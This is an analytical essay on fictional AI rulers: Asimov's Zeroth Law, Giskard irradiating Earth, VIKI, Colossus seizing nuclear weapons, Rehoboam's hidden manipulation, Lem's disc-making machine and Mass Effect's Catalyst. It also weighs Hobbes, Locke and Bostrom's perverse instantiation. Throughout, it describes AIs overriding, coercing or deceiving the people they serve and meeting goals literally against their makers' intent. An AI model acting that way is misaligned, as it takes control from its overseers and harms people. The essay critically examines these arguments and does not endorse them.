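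There are two ways to read a rule against harm, and they can give opposite answers. Let *h*ᵢ be the harm that a plan would do to person *i*. If the rule protects each person separately, the robot must reject any plan in which even one *h*ᵢ is greater than zero. If the rule protects people as a group, the robot adds up all the harms,

*H* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ,

and picks the plan with the smallest total.

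Once the robot adds up harms, nobody has guaranteed protection. Suppose a death counts as a million units of harm and an hour's delay counts as one. The robot should then let one person die to spare 1,000,001 commuters an hour in traffic. Giving death a larger number only raises the number of commuters needed.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that this way of reasoning doesn't take seriously that people are separate. It makes sense to put up with an hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because the same person has the pain and gets the benefit. Robbie's rescue is similar, since the girl who loses her breath also escapes the tractor. But Villafranca loses his career while other people get a more stable economy.

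In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a man trapped by equipment in a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a football match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers shouldn't wait until the match is over, however many people are watching. Simply adding up the harms would mean that enough disappointed viewers could outweigh the man's pain.

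Never adding harms up has problems too. An ambulance crew who can reach either five dying people or one should surely go to the five, and the obvious reason is that five is more than one. A robot that could never accept harm to anyone would also be useless in an emergency where someone would suffer whatever it did. Most people accept some trade-offs but want a limit on how much any one person can lose. Calvin's Machines have such a limit, because they may do only minimal harm. Asimov removed it when he returned to the idea thirty-five years later.

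### Giskard and the radioactive Earth

In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robot Daneel Olivaw works out what he calls the Zeroth Law, that a robot may not harm humanity or let humanity come to harm. It ranks above the other three laws, so a robot may injure a person if humanity's good requires it. Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel* traces the idea to the dying words of Elijah Baley, Daneel's former detective partner. Baley told him to think of each human life as a thread in a tapestry and not to dwell on the loss of a single thread.

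The chance to apply it comes when two men from the Spacer worlds, the older human colonies, set out to make the Earth's crust radioactive. Giskard, a robot who can read and adjust minds, stops one of them, Amadiro, but lets the other, Mandamus, go ahead. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, he does so because he has decided that a long, slow death for the planet is in humanity's best interests. The process will take about 150 years, giving people time to leave, and having to leave will drive them to settle the galaxy. Reger credits this decision to Daneel with Giskard's help, but in the novel Giskard makes it and explains it to Daneel afterwards.

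His weakest premise is that only this plan would work. According to Fandom, he had already been using his powers to encourage emigration, and had reprogrammed some of Earth's robots to make officials friendlier to the idea. Continuing those efforts would have been slower and might have failed, but it would not have taken away the home of billions of people who knew nothing about the decision.

Giskard isn't sure he is right, because the harm to the people of Earth is certain but the benefit depends on a forecast of thousands of years of history. The conflict destroys his brain, and he passes his mental powers on to Daneel before he stops working. Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation of Asimov's *The Caves of Steel* had anticipated this problem by changing one of Baley's thoughts to say that a robot could harm a person only if it could prove that the harm would ultimately benefit humanity.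 Giskard had no proof, so under that rule he would have had to stop both men.

In Asimov's later history, people do spread across the galaxy and establish an empire. That seems to support Giskard's forecast, but he might have been lucky, and nobody in the novels can find out what would have happened if he had saved the Earth.

### Humanity as a single organism

*Foundation and Earth* (1986) takes place about twenty thousand years after Daneel's manufacture. He now lives inside the moon, and has tried and failed to restore the Earth's soil. He tells Golan Trevize, a traveller searching for the Earth, that the Zeroth Law didn't work in practice. He explains that a robot can estimate an injury to a person, but "Humanity is an abstraction."

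"Humanity" might mean everyone now alive, everyone who will ever live, or the species regardless of how its members are doing. Giskard's decision looks terrible if humanity means the people alive at the time, and may look excellent if it includes trillions of descendants on other planets. The Zeroth Law doesn't specify which meaning Giskard should have used.

Daneel's remedy is to make humanity into something he can measure. He has founded Gaia, a planet where the people, animals, plants and rocks share one mind, and he hopes to extend this mind to the whole galaxy and call it Galaxia. Because Galaxia would be a single organism, harm to it would be as definite as harm to a person. Galaxia would also avoid Rawls's objection, because if everyone were part of one being, whoever suffered the harm would also receive the benefit. But it would abolish the separate people whom Rawls wanted to protect.

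Daneel couldn't build even Gaia out of ordinary people. He had to give its inhabitants brains with an equivalent of the Three Laws and a tendency to value the whole above their own individuality. The Laws also prevent him from choosing Galaxia for everyone, since he might be doing harm, so he leaves one man, Trevize, to decide for the galaxy.

Trevize chooses Galaxia, and his reasoning has the same form as the machine's argument, with humanity's survival coming first. He argues that invaders from another galaxy might one day turn divided human beings against one another, and that only a single galactic mind could resist them. He admits that nobody has ever met such invaders. He also refuses to merge his own brain with Daneel's, because he won't give up his individuality while everyone else keeps theirs. Daneel had in fact wanted Fallom, a child travelling with Trevize's party, so that he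 could live until Galaxia is ready, and nobody in the scene asks her whether she agrees.

In Reger's reading, Asimov's characters accept the galactic mind as a natural and desirable destination. But the novel ends less comfortably. Trevize reassures himself that the enemy isn't already among them, and avoids looking at Fallom, who comes from a strain of humanity so altered that it is nearly another species.

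### VIKI and Sonny

The film *I, Robot* (2004) borrows from "The Evitable Conflict" and gives the Machines' role to VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer in Chicago in 2035. VIKI takes control of the company's new household robots, which order people back into their homes and attack those who resist. VIKI comes much closer than the Machines to ruling by open threat.

VIKI says its understanding of the Three Laws has evolved. It argues that people gave robots the job of keeping them safe, yet they go on fighting wars, poisoning the Earth and finding new ways to destroy themselves. It compares people to children and says robots must save them from themselves. "To protect humanity, some humans must be sacrificed," it explains, and people must also surrender some freedoms. Like Calvin's Machines, VIKI justifies harming people as a way to save a greater number, but it drops the Machines'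 rule that the harm must be minimal.

The film has already shown a robot making this kind of calculation on a small scale. After a road accident, Del Spooner, the detective hero, and a twelve-year-old girl called Sarah were trapped in separate cars in a river. A passing robot had time to rescue only one of them. It calculated that Spooner had a 45 per cent chance of survival and Sarah had 11 per cent, so it saved him. He has hated robots ever since, because he thinks 11 per cent was more than enough and a human would have known it.

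The calculation still favors saving Spooner if it counts years of life instead of lives. If Sarah had 70 years ahead of her and Spooner had 45, saving her was worth 0.11 × 70, or about 8 expected years, and saving him was worth 0.45 × 45, or about 20. Spooner thinks an adult should give up his place to a child even when the odds are against her, so he isn't asking for a better calculation. The robot could have obeyed a rule like that if its makers had given it one.

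Sonny, a robot who helps Spooner, makes a similar objection to VIKI. When VIKI asks whether he sees the logic of its plan, he says that he does, but that it seems "too heartless". He accepts the logic, although the film treats this as a contest between heart and logic. He rejects premise 1 by denying that the survival of humanity outranks everything VIKI would do to particular people. He doesn't dispute the danger or argue that a gentler plan would work, though he could have made a decent case for a gentler plan. He also isn't mainly questioning VIKI's authority, because the plan would be just as heartless if an elected government carried it out.

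Sonny can also act on his objection, because Alfred Lanning, the scientist who devised the Three Laws in the film, gave him a second processing system that lets him choose whether to obey them. Sonny is the only robot with that freedom, and he uses it to help destroy VIKI.

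## Peace and order by command

Unlike Asimov's Machines, which keep their rule secret, the computer in the British writer D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) announces its rule to the world and warns people what will happen if they resist. Its goal is to prevent war, and it enforces that goal with the American nuclear missiles its builders have put under its control. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps most of the plot.

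### How Colossus takes control

Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, seals it inside the Rocky Mountains so that no enemy can sabotage it. Sledge made much the same mistake with the humanoids. In the novel Forbin has misgivings, but the President is eager to go ahead. In *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, Dellinger (2019) describes a worried colleague who suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*. Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else.

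The film's President tells the world that Colossus will decide better than any human being, because it can absorb more knowledge and feels no fear, hate or envy. "It cannot act at all so long as there is no threat," he says in the transcript in *Overview — Colossus* (2019). USC's *Colossus* finds him "bizarrely complacent". His argument has some merit because a frightened officer could start a nuclear war by mistake, but so could a calm machine. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five.

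Soon after Colossus starts running, it detects Guardian, a similar computer in the Soviet Union, and asks for a link. The two governments agree, but they become alarmed when the computers start exchanging mathematics that nobody can follow, and they cut the link. Each computer then fires a missile at the other's country. In the film, the Americans reconnect in time for Colossus to shoot down the missile heading for Texas, but the missile Colossus fired destroys a Russian town. The first threat Colossus acts on is therefore its own side's decision to cut the link.

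After that the two computers work together and eventually merge. They have Guardian's designer killed, keep Forbin under constant watch, and order the execution of technicians who try to overload the system.

### The closing broadcast

Near the end of the film, Colossus tells the world to choose "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death."

Colossus first claims that it has done its job: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." This is true in the sense that neither superpower can now attack the other, though Colossus evidently doesn't count its own attacks as war. American and Soviet engineers have been secretly disarming warheads, and Colossus interrupts its speech to punish them. According to the text of the broadcast in the forum thread *Collosus*, it detonates two missiles in their silos, one in Death Valley and one in Ukraine.

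By calling mass death a kind of peace, Colossus also makes its threat believable. It was built to prevent war, and killing everyone would achieve that. Williamson's humanoids could never make the same threat, because carrying it out would defeat their directive.

Colossus then says it had to kill thousands to establish control and save millions later. Suppose it has killed 50,000 people, and a nuclear war would kill 500 million. On a simple count of deaths, the killings are justified if they make that war less likely by more than one chance in 10,000, and almost any story about the future would pass that test. But the computers already controlled both arsenals when they fired the first missiles, so they could have prevented a nuclear war between the superpowers by refusing to launch for anybody. Colossus might answer that the two governments would have taken the missiles back, and that other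 countries had weapons too. Those would be reasons to guard the missiles closely, but much weaker reasons to govern the world.

Colossus next promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease. Overpopulation is the worrying item because a ruler this willing to kill could end it by killing people. The film doesn't show whether Colossus can keep these promises. The only large project Colossus announces is a bigger computer on Crete, and it leaves people to work out where the island's 500,000 inhabitants should go.

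In return, people must obey. Colossus expects them to complain about losing their freedom and tells them that "Freedom is an illusion" and that they will lose only "the emotion of pride". It adds that being dominated by a machine hurts human pride less than being dominated by other people. Its claim about freedom conflicts with its earlier promise to "restrain man", since people without freedom would have nothing to restrain.

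In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that depending on things, unlike depending on other people, does not damage freedom. He thought that if laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, obeying them would be like depending on things. A computer that launched missiles only under fixed, published conditions might come close to such a law. But Colossus spies, bargains, takes revenge and changes its demands, so living under it is much more like living under a person.

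Colossus finally claims that people will come to approve. In the version that TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes, it says they will defend it out of self-interest, "the most enduring trait in man". It also tells Forbin that people will regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". USC's *Evil AI @ The Movies* jokes that getting two of the three isn't bad.

Parents rely on a similar prediction when they make a child go to the dentist. In "Paternalism" (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin called this future-oriented consent, because the parent is betting that the child will later see that the restriction was wise. The bet is fair only if the child grows up able to disagree. Colossus controls what people can do and hear, and kills those who work against it, so the public's later approval would be poor evidence that it had been right.

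Forbin answers, "Never!" He doesn't deny that the peace is real or that Colossus will cure disease. His answer makes better sense as a vow than as a prediction of his own feelings. He has watched Colossus kill his colleagues, and he refuses to let anything it does for him later make up for that. If it is a prediction, the novel leaves open that he is wrong by ending with "Never?"

### How the sequels change the verdict

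*The Fall of Colossus* (1974) is set five years later, when many people do love the computer and a movement called the Sect worships it as a god. Hachette's *The Fall of Colossus* describes constant surveillance and a ban on art and abstract creation. Colossus also experiments on human emotion. Dellinger describes one experiment to see whether an artist will give up his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, which he does.

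Forbin's wife Cleo belongs to the resistance. Following radio instructions from Mars, Forbin and the rebels strip Colossus of its memory, and only then learn that it had been preparing to defend the Earth against the Martians. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians arrive and demand half the world's oxygen, which would kill about a quarter of the population. Forbin's side reactivates Colossus, but it decides to let the Martians take the oxygen because it has calculated that the Sun will one day swallow the Earth but not Mars, and humanity will need Mars as a refuge. Forbin dies destroying the machine that collects the oxygen. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a much slower method that spares human life, and Colossus remains humanity's guardian until people have learned to guard themselves.

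Jones ends the trilogy by accepting the ruler he rejected in the first book. One reader in the *Collosus* thread wanted the computer dead for most of the second novel, then came to see a benefit in "subjugation to a Lesser Evil". But Jones has to bring in invaders from Mars to justify this ending, and the rebels could hardly have planned for them. Colossus knew about the danger and apparently told no one. The rebels might have reconsidered if it had warned them. The new time limit is an improvement, provided someone other than Colossus can decide when people are ready.

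### Hobbes's bargain

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes set out the case for a ruler like Colossus in *Leviathan* (1651), after years of civil war. In brief:

1. Without a power strong enough to keep everyone in check, people live in constant danger of war.
2. That danger is worse than obedience to almost any ruler.
3. Only a ruler whom nobody can resist will end it.
4. So people should obey such a ruler.

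The first premise doesn't require people to be wicked. Two neighbours may both prefer peace, but if each fears that the other will attack, each has a reason to attack first. Hobbes called this cause of war "diffidence", meaning distrust. It describes the Cold War fairly well, and Colossus does the most good by reducing it, because once neither government can launch a missile, neither needs to fear that the other will.

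Hobbes would not have objected to Colossus ruling by threats. He held that people who submit to a conqueror to save their lives are as bound by their promise as people who choose a king together, because both act from fear, either of the conqueror or of one another. Most people would say that a promise made at gunpoint is not binding. Hobbes could reply that few governments began with a better claim to rule.

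Hobbes did limit the duty to obey. It lasts only as long as the ruler can protect people, and nobody has to submit quietly to being killed. On this view, the technicians whom Colossus condemned were entitled to resist. Hobbes also expected a sensible ruler to leave much of life alone, letting people choose their own homes, food and trades and bring up their children as they thought best. But he let the ruler decide where to stop and allowed censorship of opinions that threatened the peace, so someone who accepted his whole argument would have trouble objecting if Colossus decided that art was dangerous.

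### Locke's objection

In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke asked why anyone would feel safe under such a ruler. He compared submitting to absolute power to escape ordinary dangers with avoiding polecats and foxes but thinking it safety "to be devoured by lions". Locke's main target was Robert Filmer, who defended the divine right of kings, but the point applies equally to Hobbes. Locke added that a person is worse off facing one man who commands 100,000 others than facing 100,000 separate men, because the separate men will rarely all want to harm him at once and he has some chance of defending himself against any one of them.

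Let *r* be the yearly chance that free people start a catastrophic war, and *t* the yearly chance that the ruler does something equally bad. Hobbes's argument works only if *t* is smaller than *r*. If *r* stays at 1 per cent, the chance of getting through a century without such a war is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. That is a strong argument for a reliable Colossus. But free people can lower *r* by signing treaties, installing hotlines and scrapping warheads. If they halved it every ten years, the chance of avoiding the war for ever would be about 82 per cent. Under Colossus, people cannot lower *t*, because the machine punishes anyone who tries.

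Hobbes answered the worry about lions by arguing that a king's wealth and strength come from his subjects, so a king who ruined them would ruin himself. Colossus depends on people for now, since technicians have to maintain it and build its successor. But it intends to extend itself into more and better machines, and this protection weakens as it needs less human labour.

Locke thought absolute power made bad men worse. That worry might apply less to Colossus than to any king, because Colossus has no greed, vanity or favourites to corrupt it. But Locke also held that people need a judge to appeal to when the ruler wrongs them, and this objection still stands. Colossus destroyed the Russian town in a dispute over a cable. If that was a mistake, nobody could make Colossus admit it or stop it from doing the same again.

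### Robot police in *The Day the Earth Stood Still*

In Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), a visitor from space makes a very similar offer, and the audience is plainly meant to approve. Klaatu lands in Washington with a huge robot called Gort. In the final scene he explains that the other planets have created a race of robots to police them. The robots have absolute, irrevocable power in matters of aggression, and at the first sign of violence they act automatically against the aggressor. If Earth takes its wars into space, it will become "a burned-out cinder". "Your choice is simple," he says, and Colossus uses the same words nineteen years later.

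Klaatu's threat is, if anything, harsher than Colossus's. Colossus kills thousands of people to frighten the rest, but Klaatu is prepared to let everyone on Earth die, including children, for what a few governments might do.

Consent explains part of the difference in how the two films treat the offer. Klaatu's people chose their robots and say they are content with them, but Earth has agreed to nothing, and later generations on the other planets can't change the arrangement either. An elected President deliberately gave Colossus irrevocable control of the missiles, but no one agreed to what it took afterwards.

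How much of life each power governs explains more. Klaatu says that how people run their own planet is no concern of his, and that they need only give up "the freedom to act irresponsibly". His robots deal only with violence against others, which even Mill would let society prevent by force. Colossus watches Forbin at all hours. When Forbin asks for private time with Cleo, who is pretending to be his lover, Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires sex. Forbin says every night. "Not want. Require," Colossus replies in the exchange TCM quotes, and Forbin settles for four. If Colossus had only prevented nuclear war, many people might have accepted it with relief.

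The choice of speaker also sways the audience, though it shouldn't. Klaatu looks human, rents a room in a boarding house, befriends a boy and visits the Lincoln Memorial. Soldiers shoot him twice. Gort, which would do the killing, never speaks. The same speech in a flat electronic voice would sound a lot like Colossus. In Harry Bates's "Farewell to the Master" (1940), the film's source, a reporter assumes that the robot serves Klaatu until the robot tells him, in the last line, that it is the master.

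The film contains some evidence for Locke. Klaatu warns Helen Benson, the boy's mother, that Gort could destroy the Earth if anything happens to him, and teaches her the words that will stop it. When soldiers kill him, Gort vaporises two guards before she can say them. She prevents a disaster because Klaatu gave her a way to call the robot off, but the arrangement he recommends to the world doesn't seem to include one.

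### Rehoboam's forecasts

In the third season of the television series *Westworld* (2020), a computer called Rehoboam governs without threats, as far as most people know. It uses enormous amounts of personal data to predict people's lives and quietly steer them towards jobs, partners and places that keep society stable. Engerraund Serac and his brother, who survived the nuclear destruction of Paris as children, built its early versions. Serac believes that civilisation will collapse if people go on choosing their own course.

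Caleb Nichols, a former soldier who works in construction, can't get a better job. Dolores, an android who has escaped from a theme park, shows him that the AI Rehoboam predicts he will kill himself, so nobody will invest in him. She points out that this makes his suicide more likely.

People whom Rehoboam can't predict are "outliers". It sends them to be reconditioned, which usually fails, and keeps those who can't be reconditioned in cold storage, including Serac's brother. Removing outliers makes the forecasts look better than they are. If Rehoboam is right about 950 people in 1,000 and removes the other 50, it will be right about everyone left, even though it is no better at predicting.

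The same problem affects Rehoboam's forecast for civilisation. It has learned how people behave while it manages them, but it never leaves them unmanaged long enough to find out what they would do on their own. The forecast could be right, but Serac can't base his confidence on past tests of it.

Serac would have trouble using Hobbes to defend his rule. Hobbes thought that laws bind people only if they can find out what the laws are, and that a ruler keeps the peace by being visibly strong. Rehoboam's subjects don't know its rules, so they can't have agreed to trade obedience for security. Nobody offered that trade to the people under Asimov's concealed Machines either. When Dolores sends everyone their own file, riots break out. The riots are good evidence that people would have refused the arrangement, though Serac could fairly say that he had been trying to prevent such riots.

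In the season finale, Serac has Rehoboam show Caleb where his revolution will lead. Rehoboam forecasts mass deaths and the end of human civilisation, but the revolution would destroy Rehoboam, and no one else checks the forecast. Maeve, an android who has been working for Serac, then discovers that he has been repeating words Rehoboam feeds him through an earpiece, so even its human spokesman has handed over his own judgement. Bernard, another android, thinks the collapse was always coming and that Serac had only put it off. If so, switching Rehoboam off changes only when the collapse happens.

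Dolores arranges for control of Rehoboam to pass to Caleb, because she has seen him refuse to take part in an atrocity and trusts him to choose. He orders it to erase itself. He could have ended its power over people's lives but kept it as an adviser, since a forecast of collapse would be very useful to people free to act on it. He doesn't consider this, and he consults nobody, although billions of people will live with the result. He and Maeve then stand outside and watch explosions across the city.

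The fourth season (2022) begins seven years later. The riots are over, and Caleb is back in construction, with a wife and a young daughter. Humanity later comes close to extinction, but only after androids have enslaved people with a parasite, so the series never shows whether people would have survived on their own.

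## Goals met in words while people are lost

When Caleb tells Rehoboam to erase itself, he gets exactly what he meant. Most wishes leave more room for error, and people told stories about that long before computers existed. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), an old soldier brings the White family a dried paw from India that grants three wishes. Mr White asks for two hundred pounds to pay off his house. The next day, a man comes from the factory where his son Herbert works to tell the family that the machinery has killed him. The firm admits no liability but offers them two hundred pounds.

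Mr White uses the other two wishes to try to undo the damage. His wife makes him wish their son alive again, and something starts knocking at the door. Mr White remembers the state of the body, and their son has now been dead for more than a week. He uses the last wish before his wife can draw back the bolt, and she opens the door to an empty road.

The monkey's paw may well be malicious. The holy man who enchanted it wanted to show that people who interfere with fate regret it, and a legacy from a distant uncle would have granted the first wish just as exactly. But a wish granted literally can go wrong without malice. In the Homeric *Hymn to Aphrodite*, the goddess of the dawn asks Zeus to make her lover Tithonus immortal, but forgets to ask that he stay young. Zeus grants the wish without trickery. Tithonus ages until he can't lift his limbs, and she shuts him in a room where he babbles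 forever. AI researchers later used stories like these as warnings, because a computer also does what its instructions specify.

### Perverse instantiation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) named the machine version of this problem perverse instantiation. It happens when an AI achieves its final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) as written, but in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In one of his examples, programmers give an AI the goal of making people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent beaming smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

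The AI may know perfectly well that its programmers had happy people in mind, but its goal is only to produce smiles. An essay from the think tank IEET attributes the programmers' oversight to human biases and filters. Someone who wants people to smile thinks of jokes and never considers paralysing their faces, so they don't think to forbid it.

Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, asks what "intention" means in this definition. People use AI largely because it finds solutions they hadn't thought of, and so couldn't have intended. When the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, it made one move so odd that commentators first took it for a mistake. Its makers hadn't planned the move but were delighted with it. A better test is whether the people who set the goal would have refused the solution if someone had described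 it to them beforehand.

Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* applies Bostrom's term to Ultron, the robot in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), who wants to save the world by eradicating humanity. Tony Stark, who built him to keep the peace, would have rejected that plan. But Ultron also resents Stark, so he is an imperfect example.

### The Phools ask for perfect order

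Stanisław Lem, who later praised the theme of Asimov's Machines, wrote a story about a much tidier machine. It came out in Polish in 1954, according to Telltale Books' *The Twenty-Fourth Journey of Ion Tichy*, and is the twenty-fourth voyage in *The Star Diaries* (*Diarios de las estrellas* in Spanish; Lem, 1971). The 1976 English *Star Diaries* left it out, so English readers will find it in *Memoirs of a Space Traveler* (1982), according to the library catalogue NC Cardinal.

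The space traveller Ijon Tichy lands on a planet covered with shiny discs, each no more than half a metre across, arranged in long rows and geometric patterns. The cities are empty. He finds a few people outside a dazzling palace, gazing at themselves in mirrors, and one of them tells him what happened. The people are called the Phools in English, and Blackwell's calls their government the Plenum Moronicum.

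The Phools' highest law forbids forcing anyone to do anything, or even suggesting it to someone who doesn't want the suggestion. When the factory owners install machines that need no workers, the workers lose their wages and starve beside warehouses full of food. Tichy asks why the Phools didn't make the factories common property. His informant is horrified, because that would have meant taking them from owners who wanted to keep them. Someone had proposed giving the workers a share of the profits, but the chief priest objected that handouts would degrade their souls.

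With the workers close to revolt, the government asks the inventor of the new machines to build one more, to rule the country. It must be strictly logical and free of sentiment. It may not order or forbid anything, and it may change how people live only through proposals they are free to refuse. The inventor asks what the machine is for, because they have told him only how it should behave. They say it should establish perfect and absolute order. A factory owner adds that it must do this in a way that pleases even the most refined taste.

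The machine first sends out small black robots to buy up all the unsold goods, which delights the owners but does nothing for the workers. It then builds the palace and announces that any Phool, of high or low birth, may come in and enjoy whatever is waiting there. Robots serve food and drink to the crowds outside while bands play. Over fifteen days, millions of Phools go in and none come out. Finally somebody screams that the palace is a trap, and the last few hundred people in the queue run away. Nobody stops them. The next night, some workers creep up to the palace and see discs falling out of the back wall.

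### How the machine keeps to its terms

The government accuses the machine of breaking the law, and the machine defends itself. It calls living Phools disorderly because their limbs stick out, some are tall and others fat, and they stop for no reason to look at flowers and clouds. Discs, it says, are regular and durable, and it can arrange them in symmetrical patterns. The patterns are attractive, and even Tichy is enchanted by the palace, so the machine has met the owner's request for good taste.

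On free choice, the machine points out that it used no force and that people entered the palace only on their own initiative. The rulers whisper together and agree that it has broken no law. They also notice that the rebellious workers are gone, and that the machine can take the blame for a crime they would never have committed themselves.

The machine then tells them that anyone who wants a neighbour or relative turned into a disc only has to tell the black robots, who will take the person named to the palace. Each ruler realises that somebody may name him first. By morning, children have sent their parents, grandfathers have sent their grandchildren, and thousands more discs lie in the fields.

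The machine's defence looks weak only here. A grandson carried off by robots has not chosen anything, and the Phools' highest law protects him too. The machine could reply that its instructions limited only what it might command, and that here a citizen gave the command and the robots obeyed. That fits the wording of the request, but only because the Phools restricted what the machine could order and forgot to restrict the services it could provide.

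They also failed to say that people should still be alive at the end. Suppose the machine scores each possible arrangement of the planet for order, and Phools standing in neat rows score 95 because they breathe and fidget, while discs score 100. It will choose the discs, because being alive earns no points. The request also didn't require the machine to tell people what a proposal involved, or give them a way to withdraw its powers if they disliked the results.

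The Phools did remember to include freedom. Bostrom describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must express this as a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every possible outcome. He adds that similar issues would arise with freedom. The Phools define freedom as the absence of commands, so a worker starving outside a full warehouse counts as completely free. The rulers had applied this definition to the workers for years, and the machine applies it to everybody.

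At first, the machine did not clearly violate its makers' intentions. The rulers wanted the unrest to stop and were fairly content when the workers disappeared. They would probably have refused the plan in advance, if only out of squeamishness, but they objected seriously only once they were in danger themselves. Nobody had asked the workers what they intended. Bostrom's definition refers to the intentions of the people who set the goal, so a machine could carry those out perfectly and still be a catastrophe for everyone else.

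Lem published the story in communist Poland, where a state that abolishes irregular people in the name of order, with the help of neighbours who inform on one another, would have reminded readers of their own government. Tichy's question about common ownership also makes the story easy to read as a satire on capitalism.

### Two repairs to the request

If the Phools had also required the machine to tell people exactly what it would do to them before they accepted a proposal, the rule would have saved a great many of those in the queue, probably including the inventor, who was one of the first to go in.

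It would still allow the machine to make the alternatives worse. Its robots have already emptied the warehouses, so it could withhold the food and leave hungry people to choose between starving and becoming discs. Under the Phools' law this would be a free choice, and it would now be an informed one too. The night of denunciations could also go ahead unchanged, because the people giving the orders know what the palace does. Even the survivors outside the palace know. Tichy's informant is angrily explaining that the machine respects liberty when the doors open again. He breaks off mid-word, says he has no time, and runs up the steps.

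A second repair would require the machine to leave every Phool alive and physically unaltered, which rules out making discs out of them. But the machine could hand out food only at fixed times and at marked points on a grid, so that hungry Phools arranged themselves in patterns several times a day. It could also offer them luxuries in return for having no children. If nine in ten accepted in each generation and the rest only replaced themselves, a population of a billion would fall to a hundred million after one generation and to a single Phool after nine. Nobody would have died early or been altered, and the machine could then make its discs out of something else. Adopting both repairs would not prevent this, since the machine could honestly explain the whole plan to everyone who took the luxuries.

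Further repairs might do better, but each one blocks only the failures somebody has already thought of. Özkural (2014) finds the same difficulty in *Godseed*, although he considers the usual arguments about AI wiping out humanity wildly implausible. He notes that a machine with the goal of maximising the number of free minds could meet it by filling the universe with identical small ones. If the machine must also make the minds varied, they may use up resources and start competing for what is left.

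Özkural also considers a rule of non-interference, under which an AI may not damage any intelligent being or shorten its life. Lem's machine could claim to follow this rule, since it guarantees that the discs will last for centuries. Özkural's proposal to give an AI a limited budget of space, time and energy is more promising. When the budget runs out, the AI stops and waits for a new command. This would work even if nobody foresaw the discs. If the machine could operate in only one town, the rest of the planet would find out about the discs while there was still time to switch it off.

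The budget helps only if the people giving the next command are willing to stop. The Phools' rulers had a chance to reconsider when the palace had stood empty for three days, but they decided things were not as bad as they had thought.

### The Catalyst's harvest

Özkural's favourite goal, which he ranks as the least risky on his list, is to preserve life and culture throughout the universe. But he concedes that a machine with this goal might "decimate humans to heal the earth" if they threatened the biosphere. Two video games give a machine much the same goal.

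In BioWare's *Mass Effect* series, enormous machines called Reapers return to the galaxy about every 50,000 years and destroy every advanced civilisation. At the end of *Mass Effect 3* (2012), the hero, Commander Shepard, meets the intelligence that controls them. It calls itself the Catalyst and looks like a small boy. "The created will always rebel against their creators," it says. Its argument is roughly this:

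1. The survival of organic life outranks everything else.
2. Advanced civilisations always build thinking machines, which will end up destroying all organic life.
3. Only harvesting those civilisations in time prevents this.
4. So the Reapers must harvest them.

The Catalyst doesn't regard the harvest as killing, because the Reapers process each species and store it as a new Reaper. Legion, a friendly machine in the second game, describes a Reaper as billions of organic minds joined in one immortal body. The Catalyst preserves species the way a collector preserves butterflies, by pinning them in a case rather than protecting the meadow where they live.

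The Catalyst believes that without the harvest, no organic life would be left anywhere. The Reapers spare younger species, as they spared humans at the previous harvest, so organic life continues. If the Catalyst is right, its plan is no more contradictory than lighting a controlled burn to stop a forest fire. Many players dismissed its argument as circular because it sends machines to kill people so that machines won't kill people, but the argument doesn't assume what it is supposed to prove.

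Players have better grounds for disputing premise 2. The quarians built the geth as workers, then tried to destroy them when they began to think for themselves. The geth fought back and won, but let the surviving quarians escape. If the player has made the right choices, Shepard can make peace between them shortly before meeting the Catalyst, but strangely can't mention this when they meet. The Catalyst could reply that a truce a few weeks old doesn't prove what will happen over the next thousand years. But the Reapers never let a civilisation last long enough to find out, so the Catalyst, like Rehoboam, lacks the evidence to settle the question.

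Premise 3 is no stronger. The Reapers can wipe out civilisations, so they could presumably destroy the dangerous machines and leave the people alone. People might build more machines, and the Reapers would then have to return, but they already return every 50,000 years.

BioWare added some answers in the free Extended Cut of June 2012, after an outcry about the endings. The Catalyst now explains that its creators built it to make peace between organic life and machines. After other solutions failed, it turned its creators into the first Reaper, and it admits that they did not approve. The Extended Cut also lets Shepard reject everything the Catalyst offers. The harvest then goes ahead, and a later civilisation stops the Reapers, apparently with the help of records left by Shepard's allies.

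The *Leviathan* expansion, released that August, introduces the surviving creators. The Leviathans ruled other species through mind control and took tribute from them. Those species kept building machines that wiped them out, and as one Leviathan remarks, "Tribute does not flow from a dead race." So the Leviathans built an intelligence to preserve life at any cost, and it decided that its creators were part of the problem.

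The extinctions the Catalyst generalises from really happened, so they give premise 2 some evidence. They are a poor sample, however, because the species were living under mind control, and free peoples might have treated their machines differently. The Catalyst is also a machine that turned on its makers, so it is one of the best examples of its own rule, and this is where the story's reasoning comes closest to being circular.

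The harvest is a clear perverse instantiation if the test is whether the AI's makers, the Leviathans, would have refused it. They have been hiding from it ever since it began. Yet the one Shepard talks to insists that they made no mistake and that their creation still serves its purpose. They had asked for life to continue no matter what that required, without specifying whose life.

### The WAU keeps people alive

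In Frictional Games' *SOMA* (2015), a comet has already destroyed life on the Earth's surface, and the last people are the staff of PATHOS-II, a research station on the floor of the Atlantic. The WAU, the artificial intelligence that maintains the station, is supposed to keep them alive. It uses structure gel, which can repair machinery and living tissue and join the two.

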